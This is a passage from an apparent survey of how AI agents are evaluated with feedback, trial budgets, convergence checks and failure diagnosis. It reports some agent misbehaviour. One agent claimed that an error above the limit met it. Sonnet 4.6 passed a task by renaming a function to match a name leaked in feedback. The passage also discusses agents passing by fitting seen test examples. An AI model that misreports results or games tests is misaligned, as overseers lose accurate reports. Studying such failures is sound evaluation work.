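| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The agents gained surprisingly little from testing their own work. Access to the build and test tools added only two passes to the total, and gpt-5.4-mini did slightly worse with them. The weaker models did not fail for lack of testing. In the self-verification scenario, gpt-5.4 ran its own tests an average of 2.6 times per run and passed 14 of 15 runs, while the 9B and 4B Qwen models ran theirs about 38 times per run and each passed two runs.

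Feedback from the hidden evaluator seems to have helped much more, but the benefit was uneven. The detailed-feedback total was 19 passes higher than the one-shot total, and 15 of those 19 came from the 27B, 35B-A3B and 9B Qwen models. The strongest model had almost no room to improve, and the smallest rarely submitted anything.

The gpt-5.4 model scored 13, 14, 15 and 14, so it hardly needed the evaluator's help. The 35B-A3B model scored 4, 4, 8 and 10. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the 35B-A3B model can often repair its firmware when the evaluator points to the error but is much weaker at building its own tests. If that is right, it could be useful to a team that already has a thorough test suite, but a poor choice for one that expects the agent to write the tests.

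### What fifteen runs can show

That interpretation is based on very few runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated how far apart two pass rates must be for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 15 runs each. The gap must be about 46 percentage points if the lower rate is 10%, 49 points if it is 20% or 30%, and 44 points if it is 50%. If the lower rate is 70%, the test has less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference even when the higher rate is 100%.

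The 35B-A3B model's rise from 4 passes to 10, or 40 percentage points, is the largest change for any model. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The drop from 15 to 14 for gpt-5.4 is a difference of one run, too small to be informative. A power calculation shows that an evaluator would need about 93 runs per cell to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. New tasks would be more valuable than further repetitions, which only show how much a model's results vary on the same five controllers.

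The totals are better evidence than any single cell. No model passed fewer runs with detailed feedback than in the one-shot or self-verification scenario, and four of the seven passed more than in either.

But the totals do not isolate the value of information, because agents in the pass-or-fail and detailed scenarios could also submit repeatedly. The rise from 39 passes to 48 therefore combines the benefits of a verdict and of extra tries. The three repetitions in the self-verification scenario give a rough idea of what extra tries alone could do. The 35B-A3B model solved the tank task all three times and one other task once, so three independent tries would have solved two of the five tasks, or 40%, compared with 27% for an average single try. The model passed 53% of runs with pass-or-fail feedback and 67% with detailed feedback, so extra tries could plausibly account for part of its improvement.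 An arm with independent retries and the same time limit would show how much. The rise from 48 to 56 is easier to interpret, since agents could submit repeatedly in both scenarios.

The self-verification scenario allowed one submission per run, yet hidden evaluations averaged 1.5 per run for the 27B and 35B-A3B models, 6.6 for the 9B model and 12.7 for the 4B model. García-Carrasco and colleagues do not explain this. The harness can't have counted the evaluator's two stages separately, because gpt-5.4 passed both stages in 14 runs and still averaged 1.0. It may have counted submissions that it refused to grade, or it may have let agents submit again without showing them the results. If agents could submit again, the smaller models' scores include extra tries, and some of those models may have guessed that their first submission had failed. The result for gpt-5.4 is unaffected in either case.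 The study's published logs cover all 420 runs and are worth checking before anyone relies on the smaller models' scores.

### When a bare verdict is enough

Pass-or-fail feedback contains almost no information, but some models use it well. The table shows how four models did on HumanEval Pro within five attempts in tests by Yen and colleagues.

| Model | Independent retries | Pass or fail | Test details |
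|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |

Sonnet gained 26 points from knowing that its earlier programs were wrong, while Qwen gained nothing. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 8 points from the same information but 64 from the test details, so it was much better at using a diagnosis than at making one. An evaluator who had tried only test details would have seen little difference between Gemini and Sonnet.

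Showing a model the full test output is not always much better than telling it only that its code failed. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which models got one chance to repair each of 394 faulty Python programs. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% after a generic request to fix the code and 60.4% after seeing the test output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 62.5% and 66.6%. GPT-4o's lowest rate, 50.2%, came with comments from a smaller model playing a human reviewer.

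Lalonde and colleagues then tried 50 Java programs with logic errors. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of them after a message that the code was wrong, 41 after test output and 37 after simulated human comments. No difference between any two kinds of feedback was statistically significant. One likely reason is that the Java testing tool prints very little when a check fails. The bugs may also have been too easy, because GPT-4o-mini had inserted them itself. These models are old, but test output can probably still be long without helping much with the repair, so an evaluator should read some of the feedback before assuming that it is informative.

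Repair rates can stay low even when the feedback is detailed. *Are They All Good?* (2025) looked at programs that had failed because of flaws in the model's reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking repaired 5.2% of them with simple feedback, 5.7% with feedback that named the type of error, and 7.4% with a detailed description of the error.

### Critics with and without the rubric

A verdict is least useful when an answer must satisfy many requirements at once. On CLBench DKR, the test of specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues measured what they call criterion repair. This is the share of the requirements missed by a model's first answer that the best of its later answers met.

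Independent retries, in which the model tried again without seeing its earlier answers, repaired 36.5% of the missed requirements, averaged over five models. Pass-or-fail feedback repaired 34.4%, and the 95% interval for its difference from independent retries runs from −11.5 to +5.8 points. Critiques from a model that had not seen the grading rubric repaired 36.8%, compared with 73.8% when the critic had seen it.

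Criticism from a second model that hadn't seen the rubric had mixed effects. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 42.0% of its missed requirements with this criticism, up from 30.8% with independent retries, while Opus 4.7's repair rate fell from 37.2% to 26.0%. With only 30 tasks per model, some of these differences are probably noise. On average, the criticism was no better than independent retries.

For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the two critics differed in style as well as in access to the rubric. The critic with the rubric gave direct instructions, while the one without it asked probing questions. Both critics asked the other three models questions, and those models' repair rates still rose by about 28 to 42 points when the critic had the rubric. Knowledge of the rubric therefore seems to matter far more than the style of the critique.

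*RefineBench* reports a similar result on a larger scale. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers on its own, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns. When it also had the full checklist, but no instructions on how to fix anything, it reached 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.7% to 4.6% on its own and to 48.2% with the checklist. *RefineBench* concludes that these models can often make a correction but struggle to identify what needs correcting.

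When a model meets a checklist requirement only after reading it, the cause may be missing information about what the grader wanted rather than an overlooked mistake. For most of the problems in *RefineBench*, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer, and people then reviewed it. Such a checklist may include points that a good answer could reasonably leave out, or even parts of the solution. *RefineBench* would need to give some models the checklist before their first answer to separate the two explanations.

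The benchmark also includes a test in which models see only half of the checklist. They fixed most of the items they were shown but continued to struggle with the others. The feedback did not prompt them to review the rest of their work.

### Advice on how to do the research

Feedback can also address the agent's method and leave the agent to find the missing content. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that search the web and write long, cited reports. Three models each wrote reports on 50 questions, and a judge scored the reports against expert-designed rubrics.

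Each model then revised its first report under two conditions. In self-reflection, it received only a standard request to improve the report. With process-level feedback, it received advice on two or three themes, such as which topics to investigate more deeply and what kinds of sources to look for. GPT-4.1 wrote the advice based on which requirements the report had met and missed, and was instructed not to repeat the rubric.

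| Model | First report | Change after self-reflection | Change after process-level feedback | Further change after a second round of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | +2.4 | +15.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | +0.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | −0.5 | +8.2 | +4.0 |

Under self-reflection, the agents did more research but didn't direct it at the requirements they had missed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 199 requirements that its first reports had missed, but no longer met 198 that those reports had met. With process-level feedback, the models stopped meeting requirements at about the same rate but met many more of those they had previously missed.

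The second round of feedback helped much less, apparently because the agents rewrote each report from scratch. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the web sources it had cited in the previous version and stopped meeting 24% of the requirements it had already met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its sources and stopped meeting 9% of the requirements. An agent can therefore score low after several rounds because it failed to preserve good work, even if it understood the feedback.

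Advice also can't help an agent that can't follow it. Sabharwal and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a financial analysis of the exchange operator CME Group, and the feedback advised it to use the company's quarterly filings. The agent found one of the cash-flow figures it needed but reported that another was unavailable. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one, and its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1. On a question about detecting deepfakes, similar advice to consult the original legislation and look for specific technical results raised the score from 50 to 79.

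### Do single attempts underestimate models?

Results like these have led some researchers to argue that single-attempt tests are unfair to models. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (AAAI 2026), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues claim that such tests "severely underestimate" what models can do. A programmer rarely throws away a nearly correct program, and an early error, such as failing to load the data, can hide that the model would have handled every later step well.

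In their experiment, an "interviewer" model compared a program with a reference solution and gave hints to the model that had written the program. The tasks were 55 machine-learning projects, each with several requirements. With hints from GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini rose from meeting 50.6% of the requirements to 58.9%, and GPT-4o-mini from 46.8% to 54.0%. But o3-mini gained less than a point, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 55.0% to 45.6%, and GPT-3.5 fell from 35.5% to 6.6%. These results only weakly support the word "severely", because the largest gain was 8.3 points and two of the five models did much worse with hints.

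The hints also gave away part of the answer. In one published example, after o3-mini failed to load a dataset of product reviews, the interviewer told it which file to change, which function to call, and the exact name and configuration of the dataset, leaving the model little to work out. All five models improved most on requirements involving datasets and the software environment, where a hint can most easily supply a missing name. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific hints may reveal solutions.

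The problem is even clearer in one of the faulty coding tasks that Yen and colleagues removed from their main comparisons. The hidden tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name the instructions never mentioned. Sonnet 4.6 read the name in the feedback, renamed its function without changing the logic, and passed. Its first attempt had failed only because the instructions were incomplete, so the single-attempt score underestimated the model, but its later success was not evidence that it could revise a program well.

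Whether a single-attempt score underestimates a model depends on what help the model will have in use. A developer with a good test suite can show an agent the expected outputs, so the score with test details is the relevant one for that developer. Someone who asks for a research report usually has no rubric and will get results much closer to those from self-reflection. Yen and colleagues similarly describe scores with test details as success with that information available.

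Evaluators who want to measure the effect of revision need to control for the information in the feedback. One way is to give another group of runs the same information before the first attempt. If those runs do just as well, the agent benefited from a better description of the task and not from revising its work. This is a real possibility, since Aphale and Singh's robot-arm programs improved just as much with advice meant for a different failure. When the agent writes programs, an evaluator can also use separate tests for feedback and the final score, so that the agent can't pass by fitting the examples it has seen.

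Another way is to leave some requirements out of the feedback and score them separately, as *RefineBench* does with its half-checklists. Sabharwal and colleagues similarly left presentation out of their process-level feedback. After one round, scores for breadth and depth of analysis, which the feedback covered, rose by 16 to 30 points. Presentation scores rose by 4.4 points for one model and fell by 1.6 and 4.3 points for the other two.

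## Setting the budget, the cost of a trial and the convergence test

A coding agent can run its unit tests hundreds of times in very little computing time, but a single large physics simulation can occupy a computer for hours. When trials take that long, an agent can reach the right answer and still waste most of its budget. The evaluator has to decide how large the budget is, how much each trial counts against it, and how accurate a result must be before the search can end.

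*SimulCost*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores agents on both accuracy and cost. Agents choose settings for simulations in fluid dynamics, solid mechanics and plasma physics, with either one guess or up to ten trials. A simple search program does the same tasks, and comparing its results with the agent's shows whether the agent was worth using.

### Choosing a grid for a shock tube

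One of the simulations is the Sod shock tube, a standard test problem in which gas at high pressure rushes into gas at low pressure. The simulator divides the tube into cells and calculates the state of the gas in each cell at each small time step. In one type of task, the agent chooses the number of cells and must not change any other setting.

1. The agent reads the equations, the fixed settings and the required accuracy, and proposes a number of cells, say 200. If it has ten trials, its instructions tell it to start with a fairly coarse grid.
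2. The tool runs the simulation with 200 cells and again with 400, and compares the results.
3. The tool returns the error between the two runs, whether that error is small enough to count as converged, and the total cost so far. The agent doesn't pay for the finer comparison run.
4. With one guess, the task ends here. With ten trials, the agent can pick another number or stop.

The error must be at most 0.01 at the strictest of three accuracy levels and 0.08 at the loosest. Density and pressure must also stay positive throughout.

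*SimulCost* measures cost in units of computation, so the figure doesn't depend on the machine. For the shock tube, it is the number of cells times the number of time steps. Smaller cells also need shorter time steps, so doubling the number of cells roughly quadruples the computation.

The convergence result in step 3 is feedback, not the final score. An attempt succeeds if its output is close enough to a reference solution found beforehand by the search program. An agent can therefore stop after seeing "converged" and still fail.

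### Two meanings of efficiency

The benchmark scores the cost of each task as

efficiency = reference cost / agent's cost

if the agent succeeds, and as zero if it fails. The reference cost depends on the mode. For a single guess, it is the cost of running the cheapest adequate setting once. For ten trials, it is everything the search program spent on finding that setting. The program uses a plain scan, which starts with a coarse grid and keeps refining it by a fixed ratio until two neighbouring runs agree.

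Suppose that a run with 100 cells uses 1 unit of compute, 200 cells use 4, 400 use 16 and 800 use 64, and that the agent needs at least 400 cells. The scan tries 100, 200 and 400 cells, using 21 units in total, excluding the comparison runs.

| Mode | Cells tried | Agent's cost | Reference cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 200 (fails) | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| One guess | 800 | 64 | 16 | 0.25 |
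| One guess | 400 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Ten trials | 400 | 16 | 21 | 1.31 |
| Ten trials | 100, 200, 400 | 21 | 21 | 1.00 |
| Ten trials | 200, 300, 400 | 29 | 21 | 0.72 |

Efficiency scores from the two modes aren't directly comparable, because the single-attempt score compares the agent with a perfect guess and the closed-loop score compares it with a search. An agent that goes straight to 400 cells scores 1.00 in single-attempt mode and 1.31 in closed-loop mode for identical work. GPT-5's higher average efficiency with ten trials (0.66) than with one guess (0.39) therefore doesn't mean that feedback made it more efficient.

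The published averages are geometric means over successful tasks only, because a single zero would make the whole mean zero. An agent that solved one task in ten using very few resources would therefore look efficient, so the efficiency figure means little without the success rate.

### What the extra trials bought

The main results cover 2,643 single-guess tasks and 2,304 ten-trial tasks on 11 simulators. The summary on the ICML website gives slightly different results, for 13 simulators. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may do much better.

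| Model | Success, one guess | Success, ten trials | Cost relative to scan, successes only | Cost relative to scan, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 80.8% | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 77.1% | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% | 70.6% | 2.3 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 67.7% | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 66.1% | 2.7 | 2.08 |

Success rose from 45–62% with one guess to 66–81% with ten trials. The gain was largest where the accuracy requirement was strictest. On tasks that appeared in both modes, the extra trials added 30.5 points at high accuracy and 10.7 at low accuracy. This makes sense because a strict requirement leaves a narrow range of acceptable settings, which a first guess will rarely hit.

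But when the agents succeeded, they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. *SimulCost* calls this "slower", although it measures computation rather than time. A loop can greatly raise an agent's success rate and still be a worse choice than a short script that repeatedly doubles a number.

In the last column, however, which includes failed tasks, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B use slightly less compute than the scan. Their failed tasks must often have used little compute, probably because the models stopped while the grid was still coarse. This is hardly a saving, since the user gets no answer.

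Other simple algorithms also did well. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible settings, succeeded on 97.8% of the tasks used to compare search algorithms, compared with 93.5% for the scan, at 1.08 times the scan's cost. Changing GPT-5's reasoning effort had no significant overall effect on its performance. At every level of effort, it gave plausible explanations but tended to choose familiar values instead of working them out for the task.

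### Examples that help the first guess and hurt the search

A simulation team usually has records of earlier runs that it could give to an agent. *SimulCost* tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five simulators by adding past settings and their results to the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Success, one guess | Success, ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 64.1% |
| Same accuracy level, with costs | 63.8% | 53.2% |
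| Same accuracy level, without costs | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| All accuracy levels, with costs | 75.4% | 46.3% |

Every kind of example improved the first guess but worsened the ten-trial search. The proposed explanation is that the examples narrow the range of first guesses but also anchor the model, so it keeps searching near the settings it was shown.

That may be only part of the explanation. With examples in the prompt, Claude did 11 to 29 points worse with ten trials than with one, even though an agent with ten trials could always make one guess and stop. The ten-trial instructions are to start coarse and refine, which may have led Claude away from a good first guess. Running the examples with a neutral instruction would help separate the effect of the examples from that of the instructions. These results come from one model from early 2025, which is too little evidence to conclude that agents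 shouldn't see old records.

### Five ways to waste a trial

Domain experts read the models' explanations and the simulation logs, and identified five recurring failure patterns.

The first is the false positive. In one task, the agent had to choose the tolerance for a program that solves for the temperatures across a heated plate. It chose one so loose that the program stopped after a single iteration. The tool's comparison run used a tolerance ten times stricter and also stopped after one iteration. The two unfinished runs were identical, so the tool calculated an error of zero and reported convergence, and the agent stopped. The output included the iteration count of 1, but the agent ignored it.

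In blind exploration, the agent keeps changing a setting without learning from the results. Another agent had to choose the grid spacing for the plate, with a maximum error of 0.0003. It tried 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.025, which brought the error down to 0.000307. Then, instead of making another large step, it tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, none of which passed. It stopped there and claimed that an error of 0.000307 met the limit.

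In the log, the agent also mistakenly ran the same simulation three times, at spacings of 0.025, 0.0245 and 0.0248, because the simulator rounded all three to the same grid. Dividing each run's cost by its number of iterations gives the number of grid points, which is 1,681 (41 by 41) in all three cases. A failed attempt can also have a low total cost. The eight trials cost 57 million units altogether, while the tool's single unbilled run at a spacing of 0.0125 cost 130 million. The reference answer used an even finer spacing of 0.01.

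Some agents misunderstood the instructions and kept looking for a better answer after finding an adequate one. In a fluid simulation, one agent's first grid converged at a cost of 2.7 million units. The agent refined the grid five more times, which raised the total cost to 40.6 billion units, about 15,000 times as much, and its final run failed the convergence check.

Prior bias affects single guesses. Many of the fluid tasks require the model to choose a parameter called beta, which controls how sharply the simulation can represent a shock. Llama 3 chose 1.5 in all 134 cases and Claude in 117, though the reference value was 1.0 for 87% of these tasks. Both models seem to have reproduced a common textbook value regardless of the problem.

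In the last pattern, the conservative choice, the agent picks a much finer setting than it needs. In a plasma simulation using EPOCH, one model used 1,000 particles per cell "for statistical accuracy", which was 100 times the reference value and took about 200 times the necessary running time. The main results exclude EPOCH because its compute use can only be measured by running time.

When the model made the first guess and a search program continued from there, success rose by 8.6 points, but the model's conservative choices also raised the cost sharply. The first guess was often so much finer than necessary that the program accepted it almost at once, but by then the expensive trial had already run. In one case, the model chose a time-step setting of 0.10 where 0.50 would have been enough, which cost 13.8 times as much.

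### When has a simulation converged?

Comparing a run with one finer run is a common convergence test, but the difference between the two is smaller than the true error. Let h be the size of a cell, and suppose that the error shrinks in proportion to h^p, where p is called the order of convergence. Halving the cells leaves 1/2^p of the error, so

error of the coarser run ≈ difference between the runs / (1 − 1/2^p)

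With p = 2, the true error is about 1.33 times the difference. With p = 1, which is typical near shocks, it is twice the difference, so a run that just passes a limit of 0.01 has an error of about 0.02.

The formula also assumes that the error is shrinking as expected, and two runs can't show whether it is. Three can. If Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ are the results on fine, medium and coarse grids, and each grid is r times finer than the last, the observed order is

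p = ln[(Φ₃ − Φ₂) / (Φ₂ − Φ₁)] / ln r

*Assessment of Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Modeling of Jet Interaction* (2026), a study of airflow from an array of fans, applied this to three grids with r = 1.5 and found an order of about 3. The medium and fine grids gave similar results, so the researchers used the medium one to save computation.

This check would have helped the agent that spent 40.6 billion units. As it repeatedly doubled its resolution from 20 to 320, the error against the next finer grid went from 0.346 to 0.206, 0.137, 0.195 and 0.262. All five values passed the loose limit, so the tool reported convergence every time, even though the errors started to grow at the fourth grid. Applying the formula to successive errors gives orders of roughly 0.75, 0.6 and −0.5. A negative order means that the results move further apart as the grid is refined, so the agent had good reason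 to stop trusting the simulation two trials before it broke down.

Engineers often report a Grid Convergence Index, which uses the observed order to turn the difference between results on different grids into an error estimate with a safety margin. *XRePIT* (2025) used a safety factor of 1.25 in a study of heated air. Its measure of heat transfer was 45.976 on the coarse grid, 55.366 on the medium grid and 57.497 on the fine grid. The last two differ by 3.7%, and the researchers accepted the medium grid as a compromise between accuracy and computation. But the observed order was 5.34, which is suspiciously high for this type of simulation, so the coarse grid may have been too coarse for the estimate to be reliable.

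If the exact answer is known, a benchmark can use a stricter test. *PDE-Agents* (2026) solved three such problems on five grids, from 8 to 128 cells per side, and compared how fast the true error fell with the rate predicted by theory. Two problems had orders of convergence of 2.04 and 2.00 against a predicted 2, and the third was exact apart from rounding. This tests whether the solver is correct as well as whether the grid is fine enough. Most real problems have no known exact answer, so the three-grid check is usually the practical choice. It takes more computation than a two-grid check, and the evaluator should state whether it counts against the agent's budget.

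### Comparing agents with Bayesian optimization

A scan makes almost no use of earlier results. Bayesian optimization instead fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting, balancing settings that look promising against those whose results are still uncertain. *SimulCost* gave it ten rounds, the same number as the agents.

It succeeded on 74%, 69% and 63% of tasks at low, medium and high accuracy, compared with 76%, 76% and 73% for the average language model. Its results varied more between simulators. It solved every low-accuracy task on one fluid simulator, where the models averaged 78%, but only 33% on a plasma simulator, where they averaged 81%. It also tends to try extreme settings early, which is a good way to gather information but takes a lot of computation when the extreme is a very fine grid.

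The efficiency comparison is less trustworthy. The reported averages at low accuracy are 2.13 for the language models and 1.05 for Bayesian optimization, described as an obvious advantage for the models. A score of 2.13 would mean the models used less than half the computation of a plain scan, but in the main results no model scored above 0.86 at that accuracy level.

Most of the discrepancy comes from one simulator, the heated plate. The 2.13 is an ordinary average over 11 simulators, and the plate's score is 16.81. Without the plate, the averages are 0.66 and 0.55. A geometric mean over all 11, which is closer to the method in the main results, gives about 0.77 and 0.59. The 16.81 is also doubtful, because the five models' separately published scores for the plate average only 9.4. The models were probably somewhat more efficient than Bayesian optimization on easy tasks, but the comparison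 doesn't show that they beat the scan. At high accuracy, the two had the same average efficiency, 0.71.

### Harder searches and better-equipped agents

*SimulCost* tests agents under conditions that favor a scan. Each task has one adjustable setting, and in the ten-trial tasks a finer value always gives more accuracy but takes more computation. With 20 possible values per setting, a scan of one setting needs at most 20 runs, while a full search over three settings needs 8,000. The benchmark also kept only tasks that the search program had solved, and experts removed unstable configurations, so agents had little chance to show they could recover from a crash. The agents had no search tools and couldn't write their own scan, as a sensible engineer would do first.

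Simple algorithms can still beat language models when there are more settings to tune. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of tuning the training of a small language model. Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor, and most adjusted 14 settings. TPE, a classical method, reduced a measure of prediction error from 0.991 to 0.9768, while the best language-model method restricted to the same settings reduced it only to 0.9862.

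The two versions of that method ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though the model could see every earlier crash. TPE, which kept a running statistical estimate of which settings worked, crashed in 11% of trials. An agent that could edit the training code directly did much better. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 0.9770, which ties TPE given the variation between runs. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical algorithm made most of the proposals and Opus 4.6 could override it in 30% of trials.

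Newer agents with tools have overtaken classical methods on many problems. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in five fields, giving each the same starting data and number of trials. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent that could write and run code beat the best numerical optimizer in four fields, including chip layout and molecular design, but lost in database tuning, 0.525 to 0.660. The same model without tools did worse than the agent with tools in all five fields. On mathematical test functions, the model scored 0.460 without tools and 0.661 with them, while the best classical method scored 0.592. Giving the agent a ready-made Bayesian optimizer did not reliably help, perhaps because it could already write whatever analysis it needed.

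A strong result may also come from memory. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, found that Claude Opus 5 beat Bayesian optimization on most of ten numerical tasks with 120 evaluations each. On some well-known test functions, it found the exact optimum because it recognized the function from the values it had seen. When the researchers shuffled and stretched the functions' inputs and rescaled their outputs, Opus 5 no longer found the exact optimum on the harder ones, while Bayesian optimization was unaffected. An evaluator who uses textbook problems should disguise them in the same way, or the first few trials may only help the agent remember the answer.

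### Setting the budget

A limit on the number of trials is easy to enforce, but it doesn't limit spending when some trials cost thousands of times more than others. The agent that spent 40.6 billion units used only six of its ten trials. A benchmark with variable costs also needs a spending limit, and the agent should know how much of its budget is left.

It also matters what the budget counts. *SimulCost* counts simulation but not the model's tokens. Chen and colleagues count only evaluations of the objective, so the agent can think and run code without using up its budget, and Ferreira and colleagues leave the language model's running time out of the 24 hours. These choices are reasonable if a trial is a chemistry experiment that takes a week. If a trial takes a second, the model may well cost more to run than the trials, and a classical optimizer with the same number of trials would cost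 far less overall.

The size of the budget can also change how strategies rank, as it did for one long run against ten short ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three strategies in which a language model improves programs over many iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single starting run was the best with forty. On another, the best number of iterations was well below the usual number, and the money for the extra iterations would have been better spent on new starts.

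*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) allows for this by recording the best result at several levels of spending. Another option is to reward early progress in the score itself. Chen and colleagues use

score = 0.7 × average quality of the best result so far + 0.3 × quality of the final result

where the average covers every trial. Suppose that one agent reaches a quality of 0.8 on its first trial and never improves, while another stays at 0.4 for half the budget and then reaches 0.9. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.725, although the second found the better answer. The weighting suits a user who may have to stop early. It may also partly explain why agents look better in this benchmark than in the 24-hour tuning test, which compares final results, because background knowledge helps most in the first few trials.

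The baseline needs the same budget and information as the system it is compared with. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each of three methods $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. One was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system for improving programs with language models, and the other two were simple baselines. The baseline that asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the one that showed the model some of its earlier working programs did so on six. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so luck may have affected some of these results.

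The prompt mattered as much as the method. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If only the loop gets the hints in a comparison, the evaluator may credit it with knowledge that came from the prompt's writer.

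## Testing whether the agent can diagnose a failure

An agent that fails, tries again and passes may not know what went wrong. It may have guessed, rewritten the whole solution, or followed a hint that gave away the cause. An agent can also identify the cause correctly and then fail to fix it. To test diagnosis, an evaluator has to ask the agent for the cause of the failure and score the answer separately from the repair.

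### Passing without finding the cause

Hermes, the agent that left a slash out of its log-file path, could easily have fixed the bug by accident. If it had rewritten the function and happened to use `os.path.join`, it would have passed without identifying the missing slash.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) measured how often a fresh try is enough to recover a failed run. Dubey took 55 failed runs by small language models, rolled each one back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue. The agents recovered 16% of the runs with no new information, 36% when told to re-check their work, and 45% when told which automatic check they had failed. When the message also included the check's findings, they recovered only 36%, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct answer. After accounting for the number of comparisons,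 only the 45% result is clearly better than chance. Still, an instruction to re-check contains no diagnosis, so an agent that succeeds after receiving one may have needed only a second look.

A repair can also pass with a fault still in the code if it removes the one causing visible trouble. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) plants known faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot. One task has two faults. The first makes the robot steer back toward its route ten times too weakly, and the second deletes a line that makes it slow down while turning. The robot fails 6 of 21 hidden test drives with only the weak steering, and 16 with both faults. It fails none with only the missing line, because a robot that steers properly turns so quickly that failing to slow down hardly matters. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected only the steering and passed every test.

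On 50 tasks with two planted faults each, Opus 5.5 produced 49 passing repairs, but only 17 removed both faults. The other 32 don't all reflect a failed diagnosis, because in 18 of them the remaining fault was a setting whose correct value the documentation didn't give, and the prompt had asked for minimal fixes. When the prompt didn't ask for minimal fixes, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 passing repairs.

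Dan therefore also tested diagnosis directly. The agent couldn't see the code, but it received a list of twelve possible causes, some of them pairs of faults, and a budget for measuring the robot. Opus named both faults on only 10 of the 50 tasks. In the steering example, it ruled out the missing line because the robot's top speed on a long straight was 0.6 meters per second, exactly the rated limit. But another line in the program also enforces that limit, so the robot would have reached the same speed with or without the fault.

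A follow-up experiment suggests that the main difficulty was working out what evidence each possible cause would produce, rather than matching a cause to the evidence. Dan gave four current models a set of measurements that only the true cause could have produced, and they named the cause on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also saw the simulator's prediction for each possible cause, they named the true one on 89 to 94. They did not detectably improve when they wrote the predictions themselves.

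### Finding the cause without repairing it

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores diagnosis and repair in the same task. Each of its 90 problems plants one or more faults, such as a wrong network port, in a running cloud system. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system. Depending on the agent and model, 38.1% to 72.6% of the diagnoses and 40.4% to 78.5% of the repairs succeeded.

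These overall rates don't show whether the agents repaired the problems they had diagnosed correctly. An evaluator can check by comparing repair rates after correct and incorrect diagnoses, but this will probably overstate how much a correct diagnosis helps, because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. A cleaner test is to give the agent the diagnosis, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) does with five existing repair agents to see whether it helps them produce correct fixes. If an agent still fails when given the correct cause, its weakness is in repair.

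*AgentTether* (2026) reports that locating a failure fairly accurately leads to a repair in only a small fraction of runs. One reason is that a correct diagnosis can be too vague to act on. *AgentTether* argues that a diagnosis leads to a repair only if it identifies the particular decision that went wrong, not just the kind of failure, such as "the agent misused a tool."

A repair may also work best at a step other than the one where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays failed runs with one action changed and looks for changes that lead to success. If an agent misreads a travel date early on, for instance, a check just before the booking could still lead to a correct booking. An evaluator who scores only successful interventions would credit that check as the diagnosis, even though the failure began with the misread date.

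### BenchTrace: reading the record of a failure

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides diagnosis into parts and tests each one on 1,821 annotated trajectories, called episodes. The tasks come from six environments: text adventures, household chores, grid navigation, science experiments, web shopping and group travel planning.

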